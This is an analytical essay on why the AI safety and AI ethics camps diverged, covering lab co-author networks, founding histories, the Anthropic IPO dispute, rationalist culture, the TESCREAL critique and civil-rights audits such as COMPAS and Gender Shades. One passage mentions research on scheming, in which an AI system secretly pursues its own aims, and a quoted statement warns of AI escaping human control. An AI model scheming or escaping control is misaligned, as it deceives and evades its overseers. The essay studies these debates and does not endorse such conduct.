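Safety researchers have had trouble with their employers too. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer about an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who combed through papers for unflattering implications. Another said OpenAI set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. If labs treat inconvenient findings this way, whoever makes them, their conduct can explain why researchers leave, but not why ethics and safety researchers end up in separate camps.

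### Whom the labs write papers with

If labs hold the safety camp together, one might expect them to be at the centre of its co-author network. Social science PhD students at Columbia University tested something close to this in *What holds AI safety together?*, a study of 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025. They started with landmark papers, added others by following forums, social media and prominent researchers, and checked their selection against four expert reading lists, including one from a Berkeley centre and a Harvard syllabus. The papers have 1,815 authors at 363 institutions.

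Their first map connects every pair of people who wrote a paper together. On a paper with *n* authors, each tie has a weight of 1/√(*n* − 1), so the tie is 1 on a two-author paper and 0.1 on a paper with 101 authors. This weighting reduces the effect of long author lists but doesn't remove it. Someone on the 101-author paper has 100 ties of 0.1, which add up to 10, so large company papers still connect their authors strongly. Authors from universities and from companies form distinct clusters on the map, but more than 95% of all authors belong to one connected network.

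In the second map, which connects institutions, elite universities rank far above Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind in eigenvector centrality, which is high for institutions with strong ties to other well-connected ones. These labs are the three largest sources of the papers, but their researchers mostly write with their own colleagues.

That result counts against any version of the explanation in which labs organise the safety camp through joint research. It counts less against the version based on hiring, because a lab can publish almost entirely by itself and still have employed many of the field's best-connected people. Authors with more than one affiliation across the papers made up less than 10% of all authors, but more than 60% of the top quarter for betweenness. Betweenness measures how much a person connects the network, by counting the shortest paths that run through them. Most of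 these multi-affiliation authors had changed jobs in mid-career, often between a university and a company.

The universities may also look more central than they are. One reader pointed out that much safety research comes from fellowship programmes, which borrow mentors from other institutions. A fellow who spends a summer in Berkeley may list her own university as her affiliation. The PhD students accepted that this could distort their map. The same reader thought 200 papers was too few and estimated that adding papers from the fellowships' own websites would raise the number to 400 or 500.

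Distance seems to have almost no effect on the map. Another reader noticed that Anthropic, in San Francisco, appears next to Oxford, while DeepMind, in London, appears next to Berkeley. If researchers mainly wrote papers with people nearby, Anthropic should be next to Berkeley and DeepMind next to Oxford. This is only a hint, because the position of a point in such a diagram depends partly on how the software draws it. Counting joint papers by city would settle whether distance matters, but the count would be relevant to the split only if it also included ethics papers, which this study leaves out.

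### Whether the labs came first

The Future of Humanity Institute opened at Oxford five years before DeepMind was founded, and MIRI moved to Silicon Valley in 2005, ten years before OpenAI was founded. In both countries, the safety camp came before these companies and then helped to create them, which weakens the case that their location explains the camp.

Of the three founders who started DeepMind in 2010, Shane Legg is the one whose worry about AI is best documented. In an interview posted on LessWrong in 2011, he ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century, just ahead of an engineered pathogen. DeepMind's early money also came through the safety camp. In 2010 Yudkowsky introduced Legg and his co-founder Demis Hassabis to the investor Peter Thiel at a party after a conference on superhuman AI. Thiel made the first major investment within weeks, according to Justen. Hassabis described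 the company's purpose more hopefully, as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else.

The record is fuller for OpenAI. In February 2015 its co-founder Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He recommended *Superintelligence*, by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* names the book as part of the motivation for founding OpenAI. In May Altman told Elon Musk by email that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. In its launch announcement that December, OpenAI warned of the damage that human-level AI could do "if built or used incorrectly".

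Justen writes that Altman and Musk founded OpenAI so that Hassabis could not create an "AGI dictatorship" (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever people can). The phrase comes from a 2017 email from another co-founder, Ilya Sutskever, but Altman's message shows that rivalry with Google was a motive from the start.

Worry about AI's dangers mattered most at Anthropic. Seven senior OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, reportedly because they did not trust OpenAI's leaders to take safety seriously enough. In 2023 the company wrote that it expected AI to have as large an impact as the industrial revolution but was not confident that this would go well. Tallinn led its first funding round, and Moskovitz and Tuna also invested. eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,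 now denies any link to effective altruism, although many consider him a key figure in the movement's early days.

The safety camp is part of the reason these labs exist, but it had less to do with where they are. Hassabis grew up in London, met Legg at University College London and kept DeepMind there although Thiel preferred California. OpenAI opened in San Francisco, near the engineers and investors it needed, and Anthropic's founders already worked there. If nobody had worried about extinction, there might have been fewer frontier labs, but they would probably have been in the same two cities.

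Once the labs had grown, they turned AI safety from a subject with a few dozen specialists into a profession with high salaries, and they gave its members real systems to study instead of imaginary ones. This fits the technical papers that now dominate the safety literature. Lab location is a strong explanation for how the safety camp grew after about 2015.

The timing fits this explanation better for the ethics camp, which took shape after DeepMind and OpenAI opened and drew some of its early research from AI companies. But the camp did not originally target frontier labs. The 2016 findings that did most to launch it concerned facial recognition and prison sentencing, for which neither DeepMind nor OpenAI sold products.

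### Strong camps without a frontier headquarters

Several American and British cities have strong camps but no frontier headquarters. The best example is New York, a centre of AI ethics where the AI Now Institute and Data & Society both started. Washington has civil-rights groups that work on automated decisions and a large centre at Georgetown University that studies AI and national security. Around Boston, Tegmark and others founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014, and Joy Buolamwini founded the Algorithmic Justice League while studying at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Oxford had the Future of Humanity Institute until 2024.

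Defenders of the explanation can point out that these cities have ties to the industry. Meredith Whittaker worked at Google when she co-founded AI Now, danah boyd worked at Microsoft Research when she founded Data & Society, and Oxford is an hour from London by train. But counting such ties broadens the explanation. If a branch office or a train line is enough, most large American and British cities qualify, and it is hard to name one where the explanation would predict no camps.

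Seattle complicates the argument from the other direction, because it has Microsoft and Amazon nearby but no AI safety community as prominent as Berkeley's. Bender and other well-known critics of language models are also based there. One could object that Microsoft long relied on OpenAI's models and that Amazon was late to build large ones, but big AI employers still do not seem to produce a safety camp by themselves.

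### The quarrel over Anthropic

Critics publicly accused effective altruists of being too close to the AI labs in November 2026, when Anthropic went public. The sale raised more than $81 billion and initially valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). On the day of the sale, Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argued that effective altruists had become too entangled with the industry and too willing to let machines take over from people, and called on humanists to lead instead. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, complained that the sale had created billionaires and multimillionaires among employees who were effective altruists or sympathetic to the movement.

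These critics are worried about jobs, shares and friendships rather than physical distance. People form such ties more easily when they live near each other, but Moskovitz could have invested in Anthropic from anywhere. Some of the apparent effect of location may therefore come from belonging to the same network.

The day before the sale, a group of public figures published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They said Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" because it warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". They also accused it of weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) says the centre, a San Francisco nonprofit, joined a coalition, but according to Hiscott and Hendrycks the centre led the effort. More than 1,000 people signed the statement within a week.

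Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, points out that the signers came from groups that seldom agree. They included Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, and Émile Torres, a philosopher who campaigns against the ideas behind much of the safety camp. Rumman Chowdhury, who led Twitter's ethics team until the company dissolved it in 2022, signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, the founder of a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. Irving, formerly of Britain's AI Security Institute, also signed.

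One would expect this if a nearby company gives its critics a common opponent. It also shows a division within the safety camp. Many people close to Open Philanthropy have seen Anthropic as the cautious developer that could set standards for the rest, while many close to Yudkowsky see it as another company building something lethal. Being near a lab can therefore divide safety researchers and give some of them a common cause with ethics researchers.

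The list of signers doesn't suggest that opposition is strongest near the labs. Of the roughly 90 people listed on the website, 13 have a position at Harvard or MIT, compared with six at Berkeley and none at Stanford. Many of the signers are mathematicians, lawyers or economists who belong to neither camp, and the organisers' contacts no doubt influenced who signed. The ethics camp is also thinly represented, and none of the four leading figures Justen names in it (Gebru, Mitchell, Whittaker and Buolamwini) is on the list.

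## The case that the rationalist community made the split

Years before any of them had a large donor or a laboratory, Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Legg were all on the same internet mailing list for transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. The rationalist community grew out of that circle. According to this explanation, AI safety took its vocabulary, style of argument and places of publication from the rationalists, so it was already a separate community when AI ethics took shape, and donors and companies only made it bigger.

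### From a mailing list to a forum

The list belonged to the Extropians, the first organised transhumanist movement, whose members helped popularise the term "artificial general intelligence". According to Justen, Yudkowsky joined as a teenager around 1995 and was then an optimist. In about 1998 he declared that the "Interim Meaning of Life" was to reach the singularity as fast as possible. The singularity is the point at which superhuman AI transforms the world.

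Over the next two decades the circle became a community with institutions and then large grants:

- **2000:** Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute, now MIRI, with money from the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins. Its first aim was to speed up the arrival of superhuman AI.
- **2001:** He published *Creating Friendly AI*, an attempt to work out how to design a benevolent system. He never found an answer that satisfied him, and he grew more worried.
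- **2006:** Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson began writing on a new blog, Overcoming Bias, about errors in human reasoning.
- **2009:** Yudkowsky's essays moved to LessWrong, a forum where readers could publish posts of their own and vote on other people's.
- **2015:** Open Philanthropy, the first very large donor, began to fund technical AI safety.

The Singularity Institute was fifteen years old and LessWrong was six when the first large institutional grants arrived, so those grants did not create the community. But it had relied on a few private donors. The Atkinses funded the institute from the start, and Thiel was giving to it before LessWrong existed. A blog costs almost nothing to run, but someone who thinks about AI risk full time needs a salary, and these donors paid for it.

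The forum also helped produce later donors and staff. About 31% of respondents to a 2014 survey of effective altruists had come to the movement through LessWrong, according to Longterm Wiki's *LessWrong*. This makes it hard to treat philanthropy and the rationalist community as independent causes.

The fear that increasingly capable machines might come to dominate people is older than the rationalist community. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, traces it to cybernetics, the post-war study of control in machines and animals, whose founder, Norbert Wiener, warned of this danger in 1960. Academics also reached the subject by their own routes. In a 2003 philosophy paper, Bostrom described an AI that turns everything into paperclips, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell opened a safety centre at Berkeley in 2016. Without the rationalists, AI safety might well have emerged later as a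 branch of computer science, sharing journals and conferences with neighbouring branches.

### How a forum becomes a field

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues describe the transition in *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024). An epistemic culture is the set of practices by which a group decides what counts as knowledge. The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina introduced the idea to explain why particle physicists and molecular biologists work so differently. Ahmed and colleagues argue that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and longtermism (the view that the far future should weigh heavily in what people do now) had merged into one such culture. A talk summary from Princeton CITP, the technology policy centre where Ahmed then worked, lists the four practices that they studied:

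- **Online community-building.** Forums give newcomers people to talk to, and careers advisers such as the nonprofit 80,000 Hours steer them towards jobs that the community considers important.
- **Forecasting.** Members estimate when powerful AI will arrive and how likely it is to end in disaster. Other members use those estimates to choose careers and grants.
- **Research papers.** Members write for readers who already share their assumptions, and often discuss the results on the same forums.
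- **Prize competitions.** Funders offer money for answers to the community's open questions, which also attracts people from outside.

One competition shows how the four fit together. In *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* (2022), Beckstead offered between $15,000 and $1.5 million for work that changed the fund's assumptions about AI. The Future Fund, which Bankman-Fried financed, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from loss of control at 15% if anyone developed AGI by 2070. It offered $500,000 for an analysis that moved this estimate down to 7% or up to 35%. The announcement invited entrants to post their work, or a link to it, on LessWrong or one of two related forums, though they could also publish elsewhere. A sceptic could win a large prize by arguing in the community's own terms and shifting the fund's estimate. After FTX's bankruptcy made payment unlikely, Open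 Philanthropy ran a similar contest and received 135 entries.

People could take part without adopting the community's beliefs. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Ahmed told Hendrix (2024) that some computer science professors took Future Fund money to get out of teaching for a semester and saw it as just another grant. Others told Ahmed they didn't agree with all the ideas but liked the people.

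Ahmed and colleagues did not examine AI ethics in the same depth, so their study can't establish that such habits are unique to AI safety. The special issue of *First Monday* in which it appeared suggests that they are not, since researchers on the ethics side had also found the mainstream unwelcoming and made their own place to publish. Jenna Burrell, one of the issue's editors, told Hendrix that she had gathered papers about power in AI that were struggling to find a publisher, including one of her own that a conference had rejected. The contributors then reviewed one another's work.

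AI safety moved much further from universities. In December 2025, the publication Transformer described a "parallel universe" in which young researchers trained, found funding and published outside them. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs beginners with mentors, had risen about twentyfold in three years. Speed was a large part of the attraction. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety nonprofit Apollo Research, said even the fastest conferences took about three months to publish a paper, which he compared to three years in other fields.

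Habit mattered too. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, reported in 2023 that safety researchers outside universities said they avoided academic venues because they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, and were too busy. The AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, admits people who have gained the trust of existing members, and a job in the field is not enough to qualify.

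This independence had drawbacks. Specialists in language processing complained that newcomers to interpretability kept reinventing existing methods. Other critics compared research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims, to the ape-language experiments of the 1970s, whose researchers saw what they hoped to see. They noted that a small, overlapping group of authors wrote most of the scheming papers. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) takes up Ahmed and colleagues' worry that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation. It proposes making researchers share their materials publicly so that outsiders can challenge their work.

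Some insiders agree. In a survey of 17 prominent safety experts about the community's biggest mistakes, excessive insularity was among the main complaints, according to Transformer. But this description fits the camp's core much better than it fits the technical conference papers that Silva counted, many of whose authors may never have posted on LessWrong.

### From difference to hostility

Several features of this culture made quarrels likely, though a separate culture need not be hostile. Even the word "safety" caused trouble, because it had more than one meaning. Wang compares the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights with California's SB 1047. In the Blueprint, a safe system is one that independent auditors have checked for harms such as discrimination, while SB 1047 was mainly about preventing mass casualties and huge financial losses. A model could pass either test and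 fail the other. Wang thinks such a loose term can help groups cooperate, but it can also convince each group that the other has taken its word.

The two camps also disagree about putting probabilities on catastrophe. Rationalists regard a number as an honest way to state uncertainty, because other people can dispute it and its author can revise it. To someone who measures error rates in software already in use, a 15% chance of catastrophe looks like false precision. The habit of asking for such numbers has spread to politics. Hendrix recalled that Senator Chuck Schumer went round the room at one of his AI forums asking guests for their "p(doom)", the probability they gave to disaster. An ethics researcher who is asked that question has to accept the other camp's terms or look evasive.

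Publishing on forums makes such arguments harder to settle. Critics accustomed to peer review find long posts full of unfamiliar terms and no editor to appeal to, while regular readers see an open debate that the critics have declined to join. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that academics used to view the community with the suspicion people feel towards "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion."

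The two camps also attract different people. In LessWrong's *2022 Survey Results*, 82.7% of respondents who gave their race were non-Hispanic white. Men outnumber others by about two to one in the main survey of effective altruists. By contrast, the four leading figures Justen names in AI ethics are all women, and Gebru co-founded Black in AI, a group that supports Black researchers. LessWrong has hosted posts on what Transformer calls techno-eugenics. A researcher who studies racism in software is likely to remember these posts, though a regular reader might skip over them as another odd thought experiment.

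Gebru's account shows how the hostility developed. At a 2023 event with Torres, recorded in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, she recalled a conversation from more than ten years earlier. Someone back from an effective altruism conference told her that Thiel had urged the audience to work on AI. This person explained that even a minuscule chance of extinction mattered more than anything else, because so many people might live in the future. Gebru thought this was ridiculous, but such people were on the fringe and she could avoid them. By 2023 they were funding and building the largest AI companies, and she felt they were "preventing me from doing my job".

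If she remembers correctly, the cultures already clashed in the early 2010s without causing a public fight. The fight came when one side gained money and influence. The rationalist explanation therefore accounts better for what the camps argue about than for when they began to argue.

### The TESCREAL argument

Gebru and Torres developed their objections into a theory, which they published in full in 2024. TESCREAL stands for seven movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism (which expects a sudden explosion of machine intelligence), cosmism (which hopes to settle and re-engineer the universe), rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Torres, who had spent ten years in these circles and worked on AI safety, said the acronym saved them from listing nearly every movement whenever they mentioned someone like Bostrom. Their argument has four steps:

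1. Profit explains why Google and Microsoft invested in AGI, but not why anyone set out to build it. The founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic took that goal from the TESCREAL movements.
2. The movements descend from eugenics. Twentieth-century eugenicists who had hoped to breed better humans developed transhumanism, which looks forward to a superior posthuman species.
3. The prejudices of eugenics, including racism and contempt for disabled people, remain widespread among those building AGI. According to DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary from Gebru's institute, the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and centralise power, while their builders use the language of "safety" to evade accountability.
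4. People who fear AGI and people who want to hurry towards it share the same dream of posthumans spreading through space. They disagree about how likely AGI is to kill everyone first.

Torres also objects to how the movements define their terms. In the interview with Hendrix, Torres said longtermists count humanity's posthuman descendants as human, so our species could vanish without what they call human extinction. Longtermists also count a failure to reach the posthuman future as an existential catastrophe. If Gebru and Torres are right, AI safety is part of the project that causes the harm, rather than a neighbouring field with other priorities, so anyone who accepts their argument has a good reason not to cooperate with the field.

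Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, the most careful reply, accepts part of the argument. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research, while the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen thinks people will die if it is delayed. Yet both assume that human minds are not unique and that intelligences descended from ours should spread through space. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whose disagreements obscure a shared belief in liberal democracy.

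But Brennan accuses Torres of treating anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding them all. Many effective altruists fear AI without wanting to become posthuman. Brennan also denies that they reason from tiny probabilities the way Gebru's acquaintance did, and thinks the real disagreement is about facts. Most of them expect dangerous AI within decades, and someone who expects that will make it a priority whatever they think about people in the distant future.

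The left-wing futurists James Hughes and Eli Sennesh reply that each of these philosophies has a progressive wing and that Gebru and Torres reason like conspiracy theorists. They were still arguing this in 2025, on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* The charge of conspiracy thinking is too strong, since the links between Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Legg and Thiel are on the public record. The link to eugenics is also real. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised "transhumanism" in 1957, was a leading member of Britain's Eugenics Society.

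The third step is the weakest. At the Truthdig event, Torres supported it with examples such as longtermists who cite Charles Murray, a writer known for his claims about race and intelligence. Such examples show that some people hold these views, but not how common they are. We also can't tell from an idea's origins whether advanced AI will escape human control.

The argument is also partly a product of the split, because Gebru and Torres made it publicly only once the camps were already quarrelling. It then gave each side a new way to dismiss the other. Torres has called TESCREAL a secular religion, and *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces the critics' own rhetoric to twentieth-century theology.

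### Where the community lives

If the rationalists made the split, it should be deepest where they and their allies are most numerous. The best geographic data cover effective altruists, who overlap with rationalists but are not the same group. Elsey and Moss, in *EA Survey 2024*, report where respondents live. Dividing their shares by each country's population gives a rather different ranking:

| Country | Share of respondents | Respondents per head (United States = 1) |
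|---|---|---|
| United States | 34.4% | 1.0 |
| Britain | 13.5% | 1.9 |
| Germany | 7.0% | 0.8 |
| Netherlands | 5.8% | 3.2 |
| Canada | 4.8% | 1.1 |
| Australia | 3.9% | 1.4 |

Estonia, with about 1.9% of respondents, would score about 14. Elsey and Moss warn against taking such figures literally, because one keen organiser in a small country can persuade nearly every member to answer. Within a single year, some countries have gone from the top ten in respondents per head to having none.

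About half of the respondents to LessWrong's surveys lived in the United States. Of the 186 people who gave a country in the 2022 survey, 51.1% lived in the United States, 10.8% in Britain, 6.5% in Australia and 5.9% in Germany. In the 2023 census, which had about three times as many respondents, 49.6% lived in the United States, 7.1% in Canada, 6.7% in Germany and 6.2% in Britain. Relative to its population, Britain had about as many respondents as the United States in 2022 and about 0.6 times as many in 2023. Neither comparison is reliable, because only 20 respondents in the first survey and 34 in the second were British.

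*ACX Survey Results 2025* has a much larger sample: 5,975 readers of Astral Codex Ten, a blog by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander that many rationalists read. By one reader's count, almost 75% of them live in the six English-speaking countries. Of those countries, the four in the table account for about 57% of effective altruists. Effective altruism may depend less on English because it spreads through local groups as well as blogs. In many countries, between 40% and 80% of respondents belong to a local group, compared with 22% in the United States and 26% in Britain.

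English mattered most in the movement's early years. Among countries with at least 25 respondents, the five with the oldest members on average are four mainly English-speaking countries and the Netherlands, where most people speak English well. Elsey and Moss suggest that people in such countries found the movement first because most of its writing was in English.

Fluency in English alone can't explain how respondents are now distributed across countries. India has more than 100 million English speakers, yet all low- and middle-income countries together supply only about 7% of respondents. Language also can't explain why Britain has almost twice as many respondents per head as the United States. A better explanation is that effective altruism began largely among philosophers at Oxford. Nor is membership per head enough to produce a split, since the Netherlands has more members per head than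 the United States but not a deeper split.

### The ethics camp's separate origin

The AI ethics camp grew out of research on fairness in universities and companies, and the history of the Extropians and LessWrong does not explain its origin. Gebru, one of the best-known people in AI ethics, told the Truthdig audience that she had not known what cosmism was until she and Torres began their paper, so she had built her career without needing to know the ideas that supposedly divided the field.

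Defenders of the rationalist explanation can answer that "split" is misleading, because the two fields began in different places, among people who read different things. That fits the dates better than the idea that a single field broke in two. But the rationalist explanation then accounts for only one of the two fields. The Extropians had no particular reason to ask whether a lender's software turned down Black applicants more often than white ones, and the people who did ask had learned to do so elsewhere.

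## The case that American civil-rights thinking shaped the AI ethics camp

For decades, American civil-rights lawyers had compared how often employers hired people from different groups and demanded a justification for any large gap. Americans who wanted to know whether software treated Black people worse could use the same method. According to the civil-rights explanation, the ethics camp inherited both this method and its idea of harm as one group faring worse than another, and that idea didn't easily cover a danger to humanity as a whole.

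### Disparate impact and the four-fifths rule

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans job discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The law firm Ogletree explains that an employer can break it in two ways. Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination, such as a manager rejecting someone for being Black. Disparate impact occurs when a rule that looks neutral falls more harshly on one group, even if the employer didn't intend it to.

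The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in 1971, in *Griggs v. Duke Power*. The company had kept Black workers in its lowest-paid department. It had required a high-school diploma for better jobs since 1955, and on the day Title VII took effect it also began requiring new applicants for those jobs to pass two aptitude tests. These requirements excluded far more Black people than white people, and the company couldn't show that they were related to the work. The Court held that the requirements were illegal whatever the company had intended.

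That left the question of how big a gap has to be. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal bodies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, according to the law firm NT Lakis. The guidelines include a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, which compares each group's selection rate with the highest group's rate. For example:

- An employer hires 120 of 200 white applicants, or 60%.
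- It hires 42 of 100 Black applicants, or 42%.
- The ratio is 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70, which is below 0.80, so the guidelines treat the gap as evidence of disparate impact.

A rate of 48% for Black applicants would have passed. Failing the test doesn't settle the case, because the employer can still argue that the job requires the practice. The applicants can then answer that another practice would work as well and exclude fewer of them. The rule is also crude for small numbers. If ten people apply from each group and the employer hires six from the first and four from the second, the ratio is 0.67, but one more hire from the second group raises it to 0.83. Courts therefore also ask whether chance could explain the gap.

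### From job tests to algorithms

The same calculation works well for software. Anyone who knows what a program decided and which group each person belongs to can do it without proving intent or reading the code. *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues, 2021) notes that researchers have been turning American anti-discrimination law into statistics since the late 1960s. People who study fairness in AI still borrow legal terms such as "disparate impact" and "equal opportunity". New York City has written the ratio into law, and since 2023 it has required employers that use automated hiring tools to publish audits comparing selection rates by sex and race.

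National civil-rights groups took up the subject in February 2014, four years before the first FAccT conference, while the White House was reviewing the effects of big data. Fourteen organisations, including the NAACP and the American Civil Liberties Union, signed the *Civil Rights Principles for the Era of Big Data*. It was the first time such groups had spoken publicly about the issue, according to the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Civil and Human Rights Orgs Speak Out for the First Time* (2014). One of the five principles applies disparate-impact reasoning to computers. It holds that computerised decisions about jobs, health, education and lending must be judged by their "impact on real people", and that systems blind to existing disparities can easily reinforce them.

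The other four principles deal with surveillance, search warrants, control over personal information and the right to correct errors. A European privacy lawyer could have endorsed all four, so even this founding document is only partly about unequal outcomes.

The civil-rights groups also had direct ties to the new research organisations. In October 2014 the Leadership Conference, Data & Society and a technology institute at the think tank New America held a conference on why big data is a civil-rights issue (Data & Society, *Data & Civil Rights*, 2014). Foundation grants helped pay for such groups, but their arguments were much older than the grants.

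### "Machine Bias"

The most influential early audit came from journalists. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), published by the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica, reported that COMPAS, software used in American courts, was biased against Black defendants. COMPAS scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of committing another crime.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* sets out the method. The reporters used Florida's open-records law to get the scores of 18,610 people in Broward County from 2013 and 2014. They kept those whom the county had scored before trial, matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth, and checked whether police had arrested them again within two years. They counted any score of 5 or more as higher risk. These are the results for the 6,150 Black and white defendants in their final comparison:

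| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Scored higher risk, among those not arrested again | 45% | 23% |
| Scored low risk, among those arrested again | 28% | 48% |
| Arrested again, among those scored higher risk | 63% | 59% |

Headlines focused on the second row, which shows that among people who were not arrested again, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have received a higher-risk score. ProPublica's approach followed a 2006 study in which a Salvation Army researcher found a similar gap (43% against 28%) in an older paper-and-pencil risk test.

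Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel objected that ProPublica had not shown the test itself to be biased, and the company behind COMPAS made a similar argument. They considered a risk score fair if it means the same thing for everyone. The last row of the table shows that a higher-risk score was about equally reliable for both groups.

Mathematicians and computer scientists soon proved that the two sides were asking for things that no realistic score could deliver together. The following equation shows why:

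false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v × (1 − m)

Here *p* is the share of a group that police arrest again, *v* is the share of higher-risk scores that prove correct, and *m* is the share of rearrested people who did not get a higher-risk score. Suppose COMPAS had performed equally well for both groups, with *v* at 61% and *m* at 37%. The false positive rates would still be 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants, because *p* is 51% and 39% respectively. Most of the gap that ProPublica found therefore comes from the difference in rearrest rates.

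A higher arrest rate doesn't show that the software is fair, because an arrest is not the same as a crime. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same behaviour, the higher rate is partly a product of discrimination, and a score that predicts it accurately passes the discrimination on. The dispute is about whether fairness requires a score to mean the same thing for every group or its mistakes to fall equally on every group. American lawyers had argued over a similar question for decades.

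*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) credits the investigation with helping to spur research on algorithmic fairness. It also finds that ProPublica mistakenly kept too many rearrested people in its data. The figures in the first and last rows of the table are therefore too high, but the error rates in the middle rows are still sound.

### "Gender Shades"

The second famous audit came from within computer science. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs that label faces as male or female. About 80% or more of the people in standard collections of test photographs had lighter skin, so Buolamwini and Gebru built a new collection from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist classified each person's skin on a six-point scale, and the researchers then sorted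 the faces into lighter and darker groups.

The software failed most often on women with darker skin. Microsoft's program misclassified 20.8% of them, the Chinese company Face++'s 34.5%, and IBM's 34.7%. None of the three misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Microsoft's overall error rate was 6.3%, and the study's main lesson was that a single average can hide such differences and make a product look ready for everyone. Gebru, who was working at Microsoft Research at the time, was testing her own employer's product.

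Gender Shades tested software that guesses a person's sex, which is a different task from recognising who they are. This is the chief objection to the study, which people often cite as evidence about police face recognition. Skin colour also varied with country, and so with the quality of the portraits. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this by looking at South Africa alone, where the portraits were consistent, and found much the same pattern. They conceded that darker skin might not be the whole cause, since facial shape or hairstyle could matter too.

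Later tests answered part of the objection. In 2019 the American standards agency NIST examined actual face-recognition programs and found that many produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Black and Asian faces as for white ones. The companies had responded quickly. When Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the original test in August 2018, Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5%, though IBM's was still 17%.

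Both audits tested systems that are now long out of date, but they gave the ethics camp a model of good research. In that model, researchers choose a system already in use, compare its mistakes across groups, publish the gap and demand a remedy.

### Audits after the federal retreat

The law behind this model, disparate-impact liability, originated in the United States, but in April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to stop enforcing it as far as the law allowed. Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) explains that this makes it difficult for the EEOC to pursue hiring technology that discriminates without anyone intending it, even though AI in hiring is officially one of the agency's priorities.

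In June 2026 the government went further when the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that the EEOC's reading of Title VII, including the Uniform Guidelines, is unconstitutional. According to the Justice Department, the opinion requires an employer to show only that a test is reasonable, is useful or serves a valid business purpose. Someone who sues must prove that the particular test caused the gap between groups and name an alternative that works equally well and excludes fewer people. Both would be hard for an applicant rejected by a secret algorithm.

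According to Husch Blackwell, former EEOC leaders answered that the Supreme Court has enforced disparate impact for decades without finding it unconstitutional. They also said the opinion relies on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined. The opinion doesn't bind the courts or repeal the statute, so disparate-impact liability will outlast the guidelines, as Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) argues.

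The guidelines may not last much longer. The federal personnel office dropped them from its own rules in July, and the EEOC has sent the White House a plan to withdraw them, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The EEOC's agenda projected that the decision would be final in November 2026 and take effect in January 2027, according to the National Law Review. *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance ‘Gray Area’* (Maurer, 2026) reports that experts still advise employers to check their hiring for unequal results. Private lawsuits also continue. In May 2025 a federal judge in California allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join together in a case against Workday, whose software screens job applications.

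This retreat could test whether federal law held the American ethics camp together. If it did, the camp should now shrink or change its subject, but little will change if the camp has absorbed the idea so thoroughly that it no longer needs the law. It is too early to tell, since the major conferences still had many ethics papers in 2025.

### How a civil-rights view could divide the camps

An audit like "Machine Bias" needs a system in use, people it has already harmed and a second group to compare them with. A forecast of human extinction has none of these to draw on, so someone trained to look for measurable gaps between groups may regard it as speculation, however careful its reasoning.

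In the civil-rights tradition, a mistake that falls on Black defendants is worse than a random mistake of the same size, because it adds to a long history of wrongs. The resulting complaint, which Roytburg and Miller describe as "deferred justice," is that people who have long waited for equal treatment are told to wait again until someone has dealt with a danger that may never arrive.

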